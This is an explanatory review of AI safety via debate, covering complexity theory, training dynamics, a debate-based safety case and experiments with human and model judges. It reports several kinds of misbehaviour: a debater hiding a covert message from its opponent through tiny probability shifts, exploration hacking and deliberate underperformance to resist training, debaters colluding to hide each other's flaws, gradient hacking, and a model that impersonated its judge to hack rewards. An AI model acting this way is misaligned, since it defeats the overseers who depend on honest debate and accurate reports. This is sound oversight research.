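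In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, Demirci and Say (2012) found that the benefit of hiding messages also depends on the judge's time and memory. In their model, only the "yes" side misses messages, and it doesn't randomize. The judge reads the whole debate but can't intervene. If the judge has a small fixed memory, a fixed number of coin tosses and unlimited time, an open debate can decide the problems in P. Letting the "no" side hide some messages extends this to EXP, because the "no" side can point the judge to a lie without warning the liar. If the "no" side has to hide everything, the "yes" side can't reply to any of its points, and the debate can decide only the problems in PSPACE.

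If the judge instead has polynomial time, memory that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, and no separate limit on coin tosses, all three kinds of debate decide exactly PSPACE. With this judge, hiding messages does not expand the set of problems that debate can decide.

### A judge with unknown standards

Debaters who don't know the judge's standards may still be playing an ordinary game of perfect information. Suppose both think it equally likely that the judge trusts only statistics or only case histories. The choice of judge is then a chance move at the start. Each leaf gets the average of the two judges' verdicts, and backward induction works as it does for a partly random judge. If the judge asks a question that hints at their standards, both debaters update their estimates the same way.

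Uncertainty about the judge can still make the honest debater lose. Suppose Alice, the honest debater, could beat Bob before one judge only by opening with statistics, and before another only by opening with a case history. She would always win if she knew which judge she had, but without knowing she wins half the time. Not knowing wouldn't matter if a single plan won before both judges.

The reduction to a chance move fails in three situations:

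- One debater knows more about the judge than the other. The debaters then have secrets from each other, and may want to randomize to avoid giving them away.
- The debaters disagree about the odds. If each expects to win 70% of the time, no single number describes what a leaf is worth to both.
- The debaters know which judges are possible but have no probabilities for them, so they can't take an average.

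*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies the last situation over a long series of questions. Each possible judge corresponds to one set of correct answers, so debaters who knew the judge would also know the truth. Several judges may share the same set. The debaters receive one verdict per question and never see the correct answer.

For some problems of this kind, adversarial debaters can't learn the correct answers, while cooperative debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A verdict gives direct information only about the transcript the judge read, and debaters trying to win have no particular reason to produce the most informative transcript.

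Wrong verdicts also increase the number of mistakes. For any fixed number *d* above 1, there is a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes when every verdict is right. On the same problem, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels lead to only about *k* mistakes when *k* is large.

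### Honest debaters with another aim

A debater often has several statements that would win, and backward induction doesn't determine which one it will choose. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues analyzed how a debater could use this freedom to pursue a second aim. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. Every claim can be accurate and the verdict correct, but the debater has also influenced what the judge believes about the cause, which wasn't part of the debate.

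In the model, a debater's hidden aim is to convey the answer to a separate yes-or-no question through the transcript. The debater maximizes a weighted sum of its chance of winning and its success at this aim, while keeping its chance of winning above some threshold.

They apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step and a shared random number settles the step. Alice raises all her probabilities slightly to convey "yes" and lowers them slightly to convey "no". Bob checks her figures against his own samples, which are too imprecise to reveal a small shift. For the least sensitive tasks they consider, she can shift every probability by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the task itself would give.

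A shift this small conveys almost nothing in one step, but the information adds up over many steps. Suppose a debate has 5.76 million independent steps, each with a probability near one half. Alice's shift adds or removes about 2,400 "yes" results, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of 1,200. Someone who knew the expected total without the shift could read her message correctly about 98% of the time.

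If Bob has a winning strategy, it still works, because it doesn't depend on what Alice wants. The guarantee about the verdict therefore holds, but it doesn't cover the message. The debaters' aims are also no longer exactly opposed. Bob gains nothing by stopping the message unless that helps him win, and if he is a copy of Alice, he may want to send it too.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a consistent drift across a window of recent steps. With a window of 256 steps, he can catch an Alice who shifts her probabilities by 1/2,400. She then wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice defending a correct answer still wins at least 60% of the time. To catch a shift half as large, Bob needs a window four times as long, and the judge has to check every step in it.

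The check can detect a constant shift, but it could miss one that varies. If Alice alternately raised and lowered her probabilities in a pattern that her reader knew, the average drift would be close to zero. Holland and colleagues present the check as a limit on the strategy they studied, and don't claim that it keeps the transcript free of hidden messages.

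## Whether training reaches the play that the analysis assumes

Backward induction describes how perfect players would play, and Kovařík and Carey judge a debate's rules by what such players would do. Real debaters are neural networks, which play as training has taught them.

Irving and colleagues propose training debaters by self-play. A model debates a copy of itself, and training reinforces whatever helped the winner. Because the opponent is a copy, it starts out as weak as the model and improves with it. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs.

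Self-play samples the game tree, which is far too large to search in full. In a tree with 10³⁶ leaves, a billion training debates would reach at most one leaf in 10²⁷. Everywhere else, the model has to generalise from the debates it has seen.

The experiment with handwritten digits didn't test whether training reaches the play that the analysis assumes, because Irving and colleagues didn't train the debaters. A search program simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. Its play was still noisy, and the noise helped the liar, which could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. With six pixels, averaging three games for each lie raised the honest program's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%.

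### Nearly optimal debaters

Irving and colleagues ask separately whether training can get close to best play and whether debaters who are close to it are honest. They hope that such debaters, though they would sometimes miss arguments, wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. They call this "far from a solid argument", and expect it to depend on how much the judge rewards a better argument compared with an exposed flaw.

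Part of the difficulty is that game theorists measure closeness to best play in winnings. Suppose two honest debaters each win half their debates, and a debater who always lies wins 49% against an honest opponent. The liar is then within one percentage point of best play. If lying instead cut the win rate to 10%, a debater within one point of best play could lie in at most one debate in 40. Training errors therefore have to be small compared with the penalty for lying, though training doesn't have to be perfect.

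Training could also reach honest play and then lose it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Since neither lies any more, they forget how to refute lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A winning strategy covers every position, including those that arise only after a lie. Once both debaters are honest, these positions stop coming up in training, so the debaters no longer practise them. Developers can make a model debate older versions of itself, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo did, but this doesn't always stop the model from cycling between strategies. Later versions of AlphaGo trained successfully without older opponents. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on best play.

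### Learning by minimising regret

There is more theory about players who repeat the same game many times. A player's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same games. If both players' average regret falls to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play converges to a Nash equilibrium. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, credit this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

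The result is about the average of all play so far. In Matching Pennies, two learners can keep swinging between heads and tails while their average play settles at half heads and half tails. Developers normally keep only the latest version of a model, which could be anywhere in such a cycle. To use the guarantee directly, they would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each debate.

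Standard algorithms for minimising regret keep track of every strategy, which is infeasible for debate. Any sentence is a legal move, so Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, puts the number of strategies at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, therefore use an AI model to do the searching. The model serves as an oracle, a black box that takes all of the opponent's past play as input and returns the reply that would have scored highest against it.

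Such an oracle isn't enough by itself. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren had proved that, for *N* strategies, an efficient algorithm with this oracle can't in general avoid regret on the order of √*N*, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰. Always playing the strategy the oracle returns also makes a player predictable. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who knows that you always choose the best reply to past play can beat you every time.

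Chen and colleagues avoid the limit with a "smooth" oracle, which adds a random amount to each strategy's score before choosing the strategy with the highest total. With this oracle, a known algorithm keeps total regret over *T* debates to around √(*T* ln *N*). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, ln *N* is about 693, so average regret falls to 1% after roughly seven million debates, ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits a stricter kind of regret, which matters when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed.

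The analysis counts each call to the oracle as one step, although finding the best reply among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is the hardest part of the computation. An oracle that could do this would immediately find the false claim in an obfuscated argument. How truthful the equilibrium is also depends on the judge. Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was not yet practical.

Buzaglo and colleagues try to make the search easier by assuming that a small hidden set of *r* strategies always beats the rest, whatever the opponent does. They give grammatical and relevant arguments as examples. Their algorithm starts from a guess and keeps adding best replies, and its computing time per round doesn't depend on *N*. But the bound on the stricter kind of regret becomes useful only when *T* is much larger than *r*³ log *r*, about seven billion when *r* is 1,000. The assumption also fits grammar better than honesty,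 because an honest argument's success depends on the reply.

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debates between two copies of GPT-3.5, with a third copy as judge. They used 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY, a reading test, and only the debaters saw the passages. After each round, the judge could stop the debate or report how likely each answer seemed. The researchers added noise by altering the probabilities that each debater saw and by letting the debaters choose their words partly at random.

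The judge chose the correct answer more often with both kinds of noise than without noise (*p* = 0.045, one-sided test) and declined to answer less often. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues tried three versions, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.017. They also didn't train the debaters or run the regret algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether repeated play converges.

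### Learning what the judge accepts

In these models the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides. Learning this is the central problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Tosca Lechner and colleagues, where the debaters know only which judges are possible and have to learn from verdicts how the actual judge decides.

Lechner and colleagues argue that the PSPACE theorem shows at most how a judge could check an answer, not how the debaters would come to know the answer or the arguments that support it. They also doubt that future AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation, since even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a very hard problem, but it probably succeeds because it has learned what real proteins are like. If an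 AI system's advantage lies in what it has learned, a theory of supervision has to cover learning.

Their first result is about what the debaters should aim for. The Proposer gives an answer and the Responder attacks it. Nobody can refute a correct, well-argued answer, so Lechner and colleagues count only the losses that the Responder could have avoided, and call the total its regret. All the Proposer's losses count, because it could always have won by giving the correct answer and arguing it well.

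The number of wrong answers can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Every debate has one loser, and a wrong answer adds one to the loser's regret, because either the Proposer lost and could have done better, or the Responder lost and had missed a winning reply.

In one example without this correction, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer can support either answer with statistics or a case history. The judge gives the correct verdict after seeing one kind of evidence but repeats whatever the Responder says after seeing the other. The Proposer tries the four combinations of answer and evidence in random order and keeps the first one that wins.

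If the Responder cares only about its losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because a perfect Proposer would beat them all, so always agreeing with the Proposer counts as optimal. But if the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unhelpful kind of evidence, the Responder agrees every time and the mistake is never corrected. On average, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. A Responder who always contradicts the Proposer has no regret, and the Proposer then finds the right combination of answer and evidence after an average of 1.5 losses. Ordinary self-play would also reward contradiction here, so the example is a stronger objection to the worst-case target than to training debaters to win.

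Lechner and colleagues then prove that opposed debaters can fail even if they minimise regret, on a problem where cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The problem has one question whose answer is unknown and an endless supply of questions whose answer everyone knows is no. On the known questions, the Proposer has to guess which of two supporting statements the judge will accept, and in the worst case no Proposer can avoid losing half of those debates. A Proposer that always answers the unknown question at random does no worse than that, so it still counts as optimal, even though it is wrong half the time if that question keeps coming up. Any Proposer that remembered the first verdict would avoid these repeated mistakes, whether or not it was cooperating.

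The main theorem gives the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed if they don't randomise. The calculation uses another kind of game tree, in which the debaters choose an answer and a transcript, and an adversary chooses the verdict and the next question. At least one possible judge must fit all the verdicts so far. The debaters never learn which answers were wrong, so each branch has to count the mistakes they would have made separately for each judge that remains possible.

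Faulty verdicts are especially damaging in this setting. Suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, and the judge gives it on three of the four possible transcripts for each question. With no faulty verdicts, cooperating debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes, however long the series lasts. If a random third of the verdicts are faulty and always give the wrong answer, the judge is right only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time. The verdicts then carry no information, and over 3*k* debates with about *k* faulty verdicts, the debaters make about 1.5*k* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also prove that if the best method makes at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, a randomised method makes at most 16*kd* on average when *k* verdicts are faulty.

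### Rewards that don't add up to zero

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But in their model, the cooperating debaters already want to give correct answers. Developers who can see only the verdicts cannot directly reward correct answers.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík argues more broadly that almost any departure from zero-sum rewards makes debaters weigh exposing a flaw against protecting their combined reward. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should point out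 the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose.

However, debaters with opposed rewards may not learn opposed aims. A commenter imagined one debater that had learned to want a human to press the button that awards victory, and another that had learned to want no current in the wire behind it. Both would get what they wanted if they persuaded the judge to cut the wire and then press the button. Kovařík replied that using copies of one model would rule out most cases like this, and that preventing such tampering is a problem for any advanced AI system.

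In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski reached the opposite conclusion about scoring. Under Demski's rules, the judge scores each statement as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater who convincingly refutes a statement gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, while a debater who concedes loses nothing further.

The unequal numbers are meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose the debater can tell a convincing lie, the opponent will refute it if given a turn, and the debate ends before that turn with probability *p*.

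- If a refutation costs 1 point, the lie earns 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, so lying always beats conceding.
- If a refutation costs 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so conceding is better whenever *p* is below one half.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are health-conscious, and the second concedes. Each AI ends with −1, but both would have scored 0 if the second had conceded immediately. Kovařík's objection applies here because the debaters' combined score is higher when neither criticises the other.

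Demski acknowledged that if every argument has a convincing reply, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Shah pointed out in the comments that the first debater could then lie, and the second might concede for fear that an honest objection would meet a dishonest reply. If the chance of such a reply is *q*, objecting earns 1 − 2*q*, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is below one half. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and later added a note to the post admitting that it gave little reason to prefer unequal scoring.

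The scheme could also make the cycle of forgetting worse. Honest debaters would concede as soon as the rules allowed, which, as Demski noted, would leave little training data on refuting lies. Irving and colleagues worry that zero-sum scoring might lead a losing debater to gamble on a lie, much as a Go player who is behind may start a risky fight because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. They suggest that judges could award scores between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss, with one side's score always the negative of the other's. That would discourage bad gambles without giving the debaters a shared interest.

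### A safety case that needs only approximate equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* tries to turn imperfect training into a limit on how often an AI system is wrong. The system does AI research for its developer inside a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

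1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly larger limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Developers can't support the second claim by checking answers, because they need debate for the tasks where they can't check. The sketch instead compares debate with an ideal computation that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every path through the tree. Developers would have to show that approximate equilibrium gives the same answers as a slightly altered version of this computation, and that on most tasks every such version is correct. Showing both would limit the error rate. The first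 part fails if obfuscated arguments win, and the second fails if small alterations can change the answer or if human judgments are systematically wrong.

To support the third claim, the developer would keep holding debates about the system's answers and actions and retrain it at short intervals. The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If a session has 1,000 actions and 1% are wrong, there are ten errors, too few for a plot that needs 50. But an average of 1% over 100 sessions would also allow one session in which every action was wrong, so the limit has to hold within each session. The sketch also assumes that sessions can't coordinate.

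The first claim has the least support. Developers can see when further training stops helping, but the system may have reached only a local equilibrium, where small changes to its policy don't help but a very different policy would. The main evidence that training can find the global equilibrium is that equilibria of this type are easy to compute for games small enough to write out in full. Debate is too large for that. A very capable model might also use its knowledge of the training process to steer it, which researchers call gradient hacking. The sketch assumes that its system isn't superhuman enough to do this.

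It treats exploration hacking as the main danger, but describes this judgment as mostly a hunch. Reinforcement can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. A debater that knew a powerful counterargument but didn't want humans to learn of it could therefore avoid ever using it. Training would level off, and the result could look like an equilibrium. The result would look the same if two debaters silently agreed not to expose each other's flaws.

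*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that the threat is realistic. The researchers fine-tuned language models to underperform on selected tasks. The models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out those abilities, while still performing well on related tasks.

The sketch therefore requires evidence that the debaters haven't passed up large rewards, though nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any strong attacks. This test works only if Bob is trying, and if he was holding back before, he might keep doing so.

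*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes judging training by the prover's average reward. This has the same problem, because a high reward is reassuring only if the estimator has learned to play well. UK AISI lists designing a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking as an open problem. It suggests letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but incomplete, so that an opponent could gain by supplying what a debater had held back.

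## What experiments with human and model judges show

If a debate is small enough, a search program can find near-best moves, so researchers don't have to train debaters. Irving and colleagues took this approach in their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six nonzero pixels picked at random. They then froze the judge, and an honest search program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels to it.

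In one version, the liar named its digit at the start, and a program won if the judge rated its digit as more likely than the other program's. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest program wins, liar doesn't commit | Honest program wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
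| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairest comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. After a commitment, the judge compared only two digits, but the honest program had to beat all nine possible lies.

For a given image and a given lie, this is a finite game of perfect information, so one side can force a win. Even with six pixels and a commitment, at least one lie succeeded on about 11% of the images. The honest program lost on these images even though it could see the whole image and query the judge without limit. The search was noisy, so some of the losses may be due to the honest program's own mistakes. The experiment tests how judge error affects debates between very skilled debaters, and the honest side's win rate here is a fair estimate of the value of the game.

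Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play the cat-or-dog version with a human judge. They played it informally and found it very hard to lie successfully, but they left a formal experiment to others.

The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reruns the digit game with exact backward induction. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four, so a computer can examine all 58,905 possible selections. It also adds a baseline that the 2018 experiment lacked, called consultancy, in which a single agent names a class of image and picks all four cells. The main measure is how often the first agent names the right class when it chooses the class it can best defend.

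With a frozen judge, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points on six sets of images. Most of that gap came from consultancy getting worse, because stronger consultants were better at finding rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. In debate, an opponent prevented this. But debate never beat averaging the judge's judgments over random cells by more than 2.9 points.

The advantage disappeared when the judge learned from the debates themselves. On handwritten digits, the consultant named the right class 94.4% of the time. Debaters who each revealed two cells at once did so about 94% of the time, and debaters who alternated single cells about 89%. The search was partial in these runs because the judge kept changing. The trained judge mostly believed the first agent's claim, and that agent was usually truthful because the judge could catch enough of its lies.

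So in this game, best play protects a judge with fixed weaknesses, but it doesn't produce the extra power described in the PSPACE theorem. That may be because a judge who sees four cells is short of evidence, while the judge in the theorem has the whole question and is short of computing time.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Nobody can search every possible line of a debate in ordinary language. Experiments can show how often particular debaters win, but the loser, honest or not, may have missed a winning reply. The results are therefore weak evidence about the value of the game.

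The experiments also measure different things. When one debater defends the right answer, the other defends a wrong one, and the judge has to pick between them, the honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. Most language experiments report this number as judge accuracy. The two measures can differ if the debaters are allowed to agree or the judge can give a third answer. Studies that train debaters often focus more on how often the trained system's own answers are right.

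Early experiments used the QuALITY reading test. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Debates this short leave an honest debater little room to answer a misleading point.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. Their debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only the quotes the debaters chose to reveal. The baseline was consultancy, in which a human expert argued for the wrong answer half the time while the judge asked questions. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges made many of their mistakes in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant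 evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has the same passage can quote that evidence. Debate was no longer effective when GPT-4 did the debating, so the benefit depended on the debaters' skill as well as on the hidden text.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. When they optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. This is the most encouraging early result for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If persuasive skill had helped liars as much as honest debaters, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

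A gullible judge can make consultancy look worse than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described an earlier experiment in which stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, and noted that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who believes it 90% of the time regardless of the truth will be right half the time.

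*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, therefore used a calibrated judge, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers trained a language model to debate itself about QuALITY passages, which the judge again couldn't read. They assigned the sides and measured the debater's skill by its win rate against versions saved at other points in training. As the debater got stronger, the judge got more accurate. Michael said in the talk that debate was the only method with a significant gain of this kind.

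Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that most of debate's positive results come from settings like these, and that hidden text is a poor stand-in for a gap in ability. A judge who lacks a passage needs someone to find the right quote and can usually understand it at once, but a judge without expertise may see all the evidence and still be unable to tell a sound argument from a sophisticated false one.

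*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. The forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* varied how much the judge knew and measured how often a dishonest debater won. It concluded that limited verification can make debate less effective as a method of oversight.

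### Judges with all the evidence in front of them

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments beyond reading tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They used weaker language models in place of human judges and compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. This is a more demanding baseline than consultancy, because a method of oversight is useless if judges do better without it.

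*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined when a visible debate helps. One model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so it can't score well by approving everything.

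| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was better at solving the problems but only about as good as the judge at telling whether a solution was correct. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when they had a critic to read, and tended to report its opinion instead of testing it. These differences may explain why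 the critic helped in some pairings and not others, but with only five pairings, this is just a plausible hypothesis.

In *When does debate help a weak judge*, the critic was free to agree, so nobody had to defend a lie. A commenter on the post said the work sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that their version wasn't adversarial. The study provides a good deal of evidence about judge error and the skill of the critic, but almost none about whether an honest debater beats a determined liar.

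Suitable questions have also become hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version, reports that its models had already mastered four well-known tests and that three others had too many errors in their answer keys. Such errors are particularly damaging here because they count an honest debater's win as a win for the liar.

### When two experts disagree

Jiang and colleagues tested debate where they thought it would be weakest, on expert-level questions that the judge couldn't answer. They took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, asked pairs of strong models to answer independently, and kept 620 cases in which only one model was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

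In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns and couldn't change it. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step that everything else depended on. After each exchange, either model could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the discussion and gave a verdict.

| Method | Average accuracy |
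|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Tossing a coin between the two answers | 50% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the more accurate model of the pair | 64.6% |

Judges were much more accurate with debate than alone, but any method that narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them correct, would also have helped a great deal. Debate did no better than guessing between those two answers. On Humanity's Last Exam it did worse, with accuracy between 33% and 44% in all four combinations of judge and debaters. Judges were also more accurate on average when the two models made their arguments without replying to each other, so the replies seem to have lowered accuracy somewhat.

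This result is serious evidence against the view that debate already works for weak judges on hard questions. Backward induction can't repair the judge's errors here, because a judge who can't follow the argument gives unreliable verdicts throughout the tree. The experiment measured judge accuracy with no text hidden from the judge, so it bears on the assumption about the judge's ability.

This doesn't mean collaboration is better for supervision. In disagreement resolution, the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer almost every time, so it did little judging of its own. The result mostly shows that two competent models can often work out which of them is mistaken, though they did slightly worse overall than always trusting the better model. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be accurate, whereas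 debate is meant for cases where overseers can't assume honesty. They acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest.

The advantage also depended on the judge's ability, which the researchers varied for one of the two pairs of models. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judge, but debate was about 3 points ahead with the stronger ones. This fits the idea that arguments confuse judges more than they help them when the judges' ability is below some threshold.

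*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied the gap between debaters and judge more systematically by varying the strength of both. It compared debate with three other contests between a weak overseer and a strong system. For a given gap in skill, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the gap grew. The researchers assumed that the debaters would oppose each other and warned that advanced ones might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

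Comparisons like this are rare. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that most debate experiments have designs that don't carry over to other methods of oversight, so these experiments can't establish which method is best.

### People who already have an opinion

Human judges' existing beliefs could make them ignore a good argument, a bias that worried Irving and colleagues. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%. Language models that imitated people with the same backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

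*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one debate, and no text was hidden from them. Across all the conditions, 507 people took part.

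| What the participants received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Advice from one AI system | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and it's the best evidence so far that debate can correct people who can see the same material as the debaters. But 57.6% is still not much better than guessing between two answers. The debate group also began ten points below the group that received advice from one AI system, so it may have gained more partly because it had more room to improve.

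The researchers also asked some people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as after a direct debate. The figure wasn't significantly above chance, so the similarity doesn't establish that people had revised their general belief.

Voting helped judges more than discussion did. The vote combined the separate judgments of several people who had read debates, giving more weight to those who felt confident. When groups discussed the debate afterwards, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but discussion can spread one judge's mistake to the others.

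The results with model judges were much less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.068). Accuracy for Gemma, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the larger models were right more than 90% of the time before reading anything, so they had little to gain. Gemma had more room to improve, and it is closer to the weak judge that debate is supposed to help.

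In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time, so persuasion did beat truth. The paper suggests that this might count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also offers a less worrying explanation, that the researchers' instructions had made the mistaken judges more committed to their view. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Developers who want a jury of models are therefore probably better off using different models than copies of one.

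None of these debaters had trained to exploit people. The rhetorical tricks in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues give some idea of what debaters might learn from such training.

### What happens when the debaters train

Experiments with fixed debaters can't show what a debater would learn to do if it were rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports the most informative experiment on this. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a model on rewards from another model. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

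The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller frozen model as judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debates, the same model also played Bob, who critiqued the solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge rejected it.

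Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

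The two-point difference at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterward, because developers who lack the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

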